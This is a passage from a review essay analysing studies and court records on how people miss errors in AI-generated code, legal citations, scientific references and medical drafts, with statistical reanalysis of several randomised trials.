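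After finishing his task, the other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The reply mentioned that attackers could flood the server with requests, a risk he said he hadn't considered. He had entered the profession before AI tools were common, while the engineer who caught the profile flaw had started later and had only about two years' experience. Two successes in 14 sessions are very little evidence about whether experience helps.

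Bappy and colleagues describe a shift from preventing security problems to reacting to them. A programmer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the ID comes from. When an agent writes it, the programmer gets working code and has to notice that there was a decision to make. The programmer also reviews the code late, when there is pressure to move on. One engineer admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said he no longer read every line.

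This account is plausible, but the researchers did not watch anyone work without AI, so the evidence for a shift comes mainly from engineers' memories. In the randomised trials, people without an assistant also wrote plenty of insecure code, so thinking about security while writing was evidently not a reliable habit before.

The gap between the interviews and the coding sessions may also exaggerate how careless these engineers are at work. The interview and task together took only 45 to 60 minutes, and nobody was going to release the code. One engineer was satisfied with his result for the study but said it wouldn't satisfy him in his actual job. He may be right, but that is another self-report, and the observed sessions are a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

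### Counting invented court cases

Court filings provide unusually good evidence of accepted errors, because other people look up the citations and judges write down what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI, most of them about people representing themselves.

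That count comes from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

The total keeps growing, but the number of new cases per quarter has fallen. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Some of it may disappear as he finds more cases from recent quarters. These figures add up to 1,390, while the database grew by about 1,620, so more than 200 of the additions were presumably older cases that he found late. The count would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully, or if judges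 stopped mentioning fake citations in their decisions.

Charlotin normally includes a case in his database only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits fake citations that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody looked up. Charlotin also told Robert that his coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is more accessible there. Of the 2,184 cases listed in October, 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

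Counts of British cases depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), kept by a barrister, had reached 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases of undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The two counts cover different periods, places and kinds of problem, so they don't contradict each other. Neither measures how often people who get a fake citation from an assistant go on to file it.

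Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Judging that would require knowing how many filings used AI and how many invented cases the assistants offered.

### How fake citations got past their readers

After a lawyer files a fake citation, an opponent, judge or arbitrator should have a chance to catch it, but Charlotin's database includes cases where they missed it. Its entry for *Payne v. State* describes two invented cases and two real ones that were misrepresented. It lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI, but does not show whether the judge consulted an AI tool or took the citations from the prosecutor. Both were trained to look up cases, yet neither caught the problems. The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the trial court's order in May 2026.

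In *ARIH Québec c. Santé Québec* (April 2026), a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and an invented piece of legal scholarship. When a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the decision-maker is there to check it. Here the decision-maker accepted the false material himself or herself, so the error went into the award and only a later court could undo it.

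Some people may accept a suggestion without choosing to use an assistant. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a British crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, which is also where a lawyer would normally check that a case exists.

People who are told about an error do not always check their work properly afterwards. In June 2026 Mike Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

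Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer who, after learning that some quotations in his filing did not exist, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases said. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The cases were real, so a reader who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong. Looking up a case's name takes a minute, but checking whether a brief describes it fairly means reading the decision. If assistants invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, the remaining errors will be harder to catch and less likely to be recorded in a database.

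### Reports, software and scientific papers

Business reports provide less evidence of how errors got through. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, June 2026) reported that a publication by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG contained false AI-generated material. The errors must have passed whatever review the firm carried out before publication. But a finished report does not show who drafted a passage, who read it, or whether anyone tried to open the sources, so an outsider cannot tell which reader missed the problem or why.

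Software failures are even harder to trace. Anyone can search for a court case and find that it doesn't exist, but to attribute a software failure to unchecked AI code, an investigator needs the code's history and a truthful account of its review. Usually only the code's owner has both. Georgia Tech's researchers traced some vulnerabilities to AI tools, but even in those cases the evidence shows only which change introduced the flaw, not whether someone read the change closely and missed the problem or approved it without looking.

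Incidents like these show that an error can get past particular people, and sometimes how, but not how often. A better way to estimate frequency is to check every finished document, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports such an audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the audit's conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented citations. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before formal review, each caught only a fraction of the errors.

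The 111 million references include some from earlier years, so invented ones must have made up more than 0.13% of those from 2025. This is a rate for finished papers, which a list of incidents cannot provide. It is not the rate at which authors accept flawed suggestions, because the audit could not count invented references that authors noticed and removed. It also excludes real papers cited for claims they don't support, a problem similar to the one in the brief with its quotation marks removed.

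## Why the experiments disagree

Perry and colleagues concluded that an assistant led programmers to write less secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues concluded that it added no new security risk. Their conclusions differ more than their results do. Neither trial found a statistically significant overall change in security at the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither did three later security trials.

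| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues | Jost and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Codex (davinci-002) | Codex (cushman-001) | Copilot on Codex | Copilot on GPT-4o | Gemini, free or paid |
| Interface | Chat panel | Inline completions | Copilot in the editor | Completions and chat | Typed requests |
| Language | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C | Java | Python |
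| People | 47, mostly students | 58, nearly all students | 25, mostly students | 44 professionals | 159, mostly professionals |
| Time allowed | 2 hours for six tasks | 2 weeks | 1 hour per problem | 2 hours for two tasks | 2 days |
| Tests supplied | None described | Yes, 11 basic tests | Yes, a basic test | None described | None described |
| Outcome | Secure answer to each task | Severe bugs per line | Share of listed weaknesses avoided | Known misuses of a library | Points out of five |
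| Statistical question | Do the odds of a secure answer differ? | Is the bug rate less than 10% worse? | Do the scores differ? | Do the misuse rates differ? | Do the odds of a point differ? |
| Result | Odds about half, p = 0.056 | Yes for code that compiled (p = 0.04); narrowly missed for code that passed tests (p = 0.06) | No significant difference, p = 0.44 and 0.36 | No significant difference | No significant difference, p = 0.077 |

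Asare and colleagues compared their trial with the first two and thought the results disagreed mainly because each trial had tested a different tool. But the trials differ in almost every row of the table, so comparing two of them cannot isolate one cause. Comparisons within a trial are more useful, because the people and the tool stay the same.

### Errors that everyone makes

In the error equation, the net effect can be at most 1 − *h*, where *h* is the baseline error rate, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, all 22 developers without Copilot left out the hostname check, so *h* was 1 and Copilot could not have made this error more common.

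Copilot could have reduced the error rate, but it didn't. If people used a suggestion every time, an error rate of 100% means that nearly every suggestion lacked the check (*q* close to 1) and hardly anyone added it (*m* close to 1). When 22 out of 22 people make a mistake, though, the true rate among similar developers could still be as low as about 85%, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

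An assistant can increase the rate of a flaw more when the flaw is rare without it. In the Stanford study, only two of the 14 people in the control group gave an encryption answer in the worst category, compared with 17 of the 33 who had the assistant. In the Gemini trial, 96% of the programs written without AI were open to request forgery, and Gemini barely changed that figure. These results support the baseline explanation for particular flaws.

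The data support this explanation less well for the shopping list in C, although Sandoval has suggested that the high bug rate hid a difference. If he is right, the assistant should have looked worst on the functions where unassisted students made few severe mistakes. Among functions that passed the tests, the two with the lowest control rates were saving the list (0.14 severe bugs per function) and printing it (0.44). Assisted students had higher rates in both, 0.29 and 0.77, but for saving the list the difference was between one severe bug in seven control versions and two in seven assisted versions. The same pattern would appear if the control group had been lucky on these functions, so the data are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

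### One flaw in four tasks

SQL injection came up in three of the trials, which makes it possible to hold the type of flaw constant.

| Task | Injection flaw without AI | Injection flaw with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Add a row to a table, JavaScript (Perry and colleagues) | 1 or 3 of 14 | 12 of 33 |
| Sign-in function, C (Asare and colleagues) | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Transactions, C (Asare and colleagues) | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
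| Links website, Python (Jost and colleagues) | 10 of 47 | 10 of 91 |

The transactions row is another case where nearly everyone made the mistake anyway. The first and last rows are more informative. If three is the right figure for the Stanford control group, both trials had a baseline error rate of 21%, so a difference in baselines cannot explain why the rate rose to 36% with Codex and fell to 11% with Gemini.

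A difference in *q* could explain the disagreement. Perry and colleagues observed that Codex often joined text into the query, and Gemini may have done so less often. The developers may also have checked more carefully, or the tasks may have prompted different code. The contrast may also be due to chance, since a rough test of whether the two effects differ gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The two experiments had opposite results on file paths, although both tools ran on Codex models. On the Stanford directory task, fewer people gave a secure answer with the assistant than without it. In the transactions problem, four of ten programs written with Copilot let an attacker reach files outside the permitted directory, compared with seven of eight written without it. The second result is weak evidence because its p-value is about 0.07 and it covers only one of the 12 weaknesses that the researchers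 checked.

### C and the other languages

In the Stanford experiment, the assisted group gave a larger share of secure answers than the unassisted group only on the C task (21% against 14%). Perry and colleagues pointed out that this resembles the New York result, which came entirely from C. A calculation from the published regression coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the assistant's effect in C and its average effect on the other four tasks.

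The two trials got similar results in C for different reasons, so together they are weak evidence that assistants do less harm in that language. In the Stanford trial, nobody copied the assistant's answer to the C task, because it kept writing JavaScript or Go. Some participants also solved an easier problem, such as printing the number instead of returning it, which left fewer chances for a security mistake. The Stanford result therefore shows roughly what happens when people have an assistant but can't get it to write C, and is little evidence of how safe its C code is. In the New York trial, by contrast, about a third of the assisted students' lines came from suggestions.

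The data support the broader claim that the task matters, but they do not separate the effect of the language from the effects of the problem's difficulty, the kinds of mistake people tend to make on it and how well the model handles the language. Asare and colleagues gave people two problems in the same language. People did better with Copilot on one and without it on the other, though neither difference was significant. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight did better with Copilot and nine without.

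### Copying, time and tests

A chat panel like the one in the Stanford study returns a whole function, which someone can paste in and submit. The New York tool offered at most 64 tokens at a time, about 250 characters, so students accepted code in small pieces and wrote their own in between. If people read a few lines more closely than a complete answer, this difference could explain why the Stanford participants did worse with an assistant.

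The copying rates only partly support this idea. Stanford participants without security experience copied about a quarter of the assistant's outputs on the encryption and SQL tasks, and the assisted group's share of secure answers was lower than the control group's by 22 percentage points on encryption and 14 on SQL. On the C task, nobody copied anything and there was no such gap. But on the directory task, people copied only about 5% of outputs, and the gap was 17 points. Since every task used the same panel, something about the tasks also determined how much people copied.

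The later trials count against the idea that chat by itself does harm. Developers typed requests to Gemini too, and their code was no less secure. None of the five trials randomly assigned people to chat or completions, so the results are consistent with this explanation but aren't evidence for it.

The case for time pressure is weaker. The Stanford participants had two hours for six tasks, and their average times add up to about an hour and a half. The Java developers had two hours for two tasks, and Copilot users finished well within that limit. Participants in the Gemini trial had two days and took an average of 144 minutes. People who want to be finished may hurry regardless of the deadline, so extra time does not guarantee careful reading.

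The tests given to participants probably explain little of the disagreement. Both New York groups had the same tests, which used ordinary inputs and missed the buffer overflow described earlier. Tests can help people remove bugs that stop a program from working, but most of the disagreement is about flaws that leave it working.

### The code around the suggestion

The two early tools also differed in what they sent the model. The New York tool automatically sent up to 1,800 tokens of the student's existing code, while the Stanford panel sent only what the participant put in the request. A model that continues a student's own code may match its quality, which would make assisted and unassisted programs look alike.

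An experiment on current coding agents shows that this mechanism can be strong. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write missing code at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. Each task had two versions that differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was, for example in whether it checked that a value fitted its buffer. The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the similar code was less secure.

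The effect was much smaller when agents added a new web application beside existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, having insecure ones lowered the share of new programs that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Insecure applications made little difference when their flaws could not occur in the new program. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so they had often copied a mistake they could recognise.

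The experiment shows that the same model on the same task can have a very different *q* depending on what surrounds the code, which makes real differences between trials more plausible. It cannot establish what happened in 2022, because no people took part and the agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were far more capable than Codex.

### Who took part, and what counted as secure

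The Stanford and New York trials both recruited mainly students, so a contrast between students and professionals cannot explain why their results differ. Background may still matter, but the findings are inconsistent. In the Stanford regression, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of giving a secure answer (p = 0.049). In the Gemini trial, people with security experience had somewhat lower odds of earning a point, but the difference was not significant. More years of programming were associated with safer code in the Gemini trial, while Bappy and colleagues found that experience did not reliably predict how their engineers performed.

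The later trials looked for flaws only in working programs, while the Stanford graders included broken ones, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In the Stanford results, the security gap between people with and without the assistant is wider when only working code is counted. Among answers that the graders considered fully correct, across all five tasks, 18 of 77 (23%) were secure with the assistant and 19 of 37 (51%) without it. Among all answers, the figures were 19% and 31%.

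A simple test on only the correct answers gives a p-value of about 0.003. That value is too small because the test treats several answers from one person as independent, and dropping the incorrect answers may leave groups that are no longer comparable. Still, this result is the best evidence in the Stanford data that the harm was real, and it rules out how broken programs were handled as a reason the experiments disagree.

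### Bugs per line, per function and per student

Sandoval and colleagues measured severe bugs per line of code. Assisted students wrote 280.9 lines on average, and unassisted students wrote 247.5. If both groups had made the same number of bugs per line, the average assisted program would have had about 13% more bugs. An assistant could therefore stay within a 10% margin when bugs are counted per line but exceed it when they are counted per program.

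The direction of the result depends on the unit. The counts in this table are sums of the published rows for functions that passed the tests.

| Functions that passed the tests | Assisted | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 124 | 92 | +35% |
| Severe bugs per line, averaged over students | | | −22% |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.11 | 2.13 | −1% |
| Severe bugs per student | 9.0 | 6.8 | +34% |

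Assisted students look safer per line because their functions were longer. Two bugs in 25 lines is a lower rate than two bugs in 20, but the five extra lines don't make the function safer. Assisted students look worse per student because they got more functions working, and each working function had about two severe bugs. The per-student difference is 54% when calculated from the paper's own totals, which do not match its rows.

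For a program with a fixed list of functions, the rate per function is the fairest of these measures because every version has to do the same job, and it shows almost no difference. The count per student matters if you expect an assistant to get more software released. It differs in the same direction as the results of the Gmail task, where Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs.

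### "No more than 10% worse" and "no significant difference"

Later papers often treat these two phrases as the same reassurance. They are easiest to tell apart with a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here are four invented results:

| Plausible change in the bug rate | Significant difference? | Less than 10% worse? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% lower to 6% higher | No | Yes |
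| 30% lower to 45% higher | No | Not shown |
| 2% to 8% higher | Yes, worse | Yes |
| 12% to 30% higher | Yes, worse | No |

A result counts as "less than 10% worse" only if the whole range lies below 10%, as in the New York trial's test, whereas it counts as "no significant difference" if the range includes zero. An assistant can pass the 10% test even when the data show that it does harm, as in the third row.

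The sign-in problem set by Asare and colleagues is like the second row. Programs written without Copilot had an average of 2.1 weaknesses. A calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a plausible range from 28% fewer weaknesses with Copilot to 65% more, so the result is not evidence that Copilot is harmless.

Jost and colleagues also reported no significant difference, but their data are more informative. With free Gemini, the plausible range for the odds of earning a point ran from 12% lower to 93% higher. With paid Gemini, it ran from 6% to 125% higher, before any correction for comparing three groups. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large harm from either version, at least for developers and tasks like those in the study.

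### Three secure answers out of 14

On the Stanford signing task, one of 33 assisted participants and three of 14 controls gave a secure answer. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039, which matches an ordinary chi-squared test. That test uses an approximation that works badly when expected counts are very small, and if the assistant made no difference, the control group would average only 1.2 secure answers.

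Fisher's exact test counts the possibilities instead. If the four secure answers had fallen at random among the 47 people, the control group would have received at least three of them 7.3% of the time. No result in the other direction is as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.073. The other significant differences in security also become weaker:

| Stanford result | Assisted | Control | Published p | Fisher's exact p |
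|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, worst category | 17 of 33 | 2 of 14 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Signing, secure answer | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| SQL injection, figure in the text | 12 of 33 | 1 of 14 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| SQL injection, figure in the results table | 12 of 33 | 3 of 14 | | 0.50 |

P-values of 0.073 and 0.039 provide similar evidence, and 0.05 should not be treated as a sharp cutoff. The more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on individual participants. If one of the three control participants with secure solutions to the signing task had made a mistake, the exact p-value would have been 0.21.

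The New York results for individual functions have the same weakness. Each group produced only four working versions of the function that loads a list from a file. The assisted versions had eight severe bugs in total, and the others had six. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but an ordinary t-test could not give a p-value below 0.05 no matter how those bugs were divided among the versions.

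### Chance or real differences

A sceptic can explain most of the disagreement by chance. A trial with 33 people in one group and 14 in the other is likely to detect a difference on a single task only if that difference is at least about 40 percentage points. A smaller effect can look large in one trial, absent in another and reversed in a third. The researchers also measured many outcomes (five tasks, 11 functions, a dozen weaknesses), so some striking results were likely even if the assistants had no effect. On this view, the trials seem contradictory mainly because their abstracts present uncertain results as firm conclusions.

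But chance does not easily explain the gap between the Stanford and Gemini trials, whose overall results are the easiest to put on one scale. The assistant multiplied the odds of a secure result by about 0.53 at Stanford, 1.31 with free Gemini and 1.54 with paid Gemini. Testing the Stanford figure against each Gemini figure gives p-values of about 0.02 and 0.005, respectively. These are somewhat too small, because the Stanford regression seems to treat one person's five answers as independent and because picking the two most opposed trials exaggerates the contrast. The trials also did not measure identical outcomes, but the gap is probably real.

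A single trial by Oh and colleagues supports this. With one model and one set of developers, the planted flaws raised the use of a weak encryption mode by 69 percentage points but left the rate of SQL injection unchanged. The developers had different baseline rates for the two mistakes, and differences in tools, graders or recruitment can't explain the result.

The effect of an assistant seems to vary between settings, but that doesn't explain why the Stanford and New York trials got different results. The two trials differed in model, interface, tasks, time and outcome all at once, and their results may not even conflict, since nobody knows what the New York students would have scored on the Stanford tasks. Gəruslu and colleagues, reviewing 24 studies of the quality of generated code, list prompts, task specifications and developers' expertise among the main influences, but their list doesn't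 establish which factors explain the difference between these two trials. To separate the effect of the interface from that of the task, for example, researchers would have to give both sets of tasks to people with chat and people with completions, each alongside an unassisted group, and recruit far more than 50 people.

### Text and answers

Studies of AI-generated text and answers are similarly split, but much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. Some experiments planted flaws in the AI's suggestions and measured how often people accepted them, while other trials measured the net effect of AI assistance against an unassisted group.

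Biro's physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, while Sharma's eye surgeons gave fewer harmful answers with drafts than without. Both results can be true because whether drafts help depends partly on how many of them are flawed. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were flawed, so missing two-thirds of the errors left a mistake in about 15% of all replies. In Sharma's experiment, other doctors rated 9.7% of the unaided answers as harmful. If Biro's physicians had made errors at that rate without drafts, the drafts would have made their replies worse. If only 5% of the drafts had been flawed and the physicians had missed the same share, about 3% of replies would have had an error, and the drafts would have helped.

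These numbers come from different specialties and use different definitions of an error, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate a real clinic's error rate. Sharma's result is also uncertain, because the difference between 14 harmful answers out of 144 and seven out of 144 has a p-value just under 0.2.

Shaw and Nave found both a high acceptance rate for wrong answers and a favourable net effect in the same experiment, so a headline reporting either result would be accurate. Tao's and Qazi's experiments had no unassisted group, so they could not measure a net effect.

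Some differences in this research are almost certainly real. In Galletta's experiment, the spelling and grammar checker both helped and hurt the same students on the same letter, depending on whether the passages it flagged were actually wrong.

Chance is also a problem. The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues got opposite results in its main study and its pilot, which had only eight people, so one careless writer could have reversed the pilot's result.
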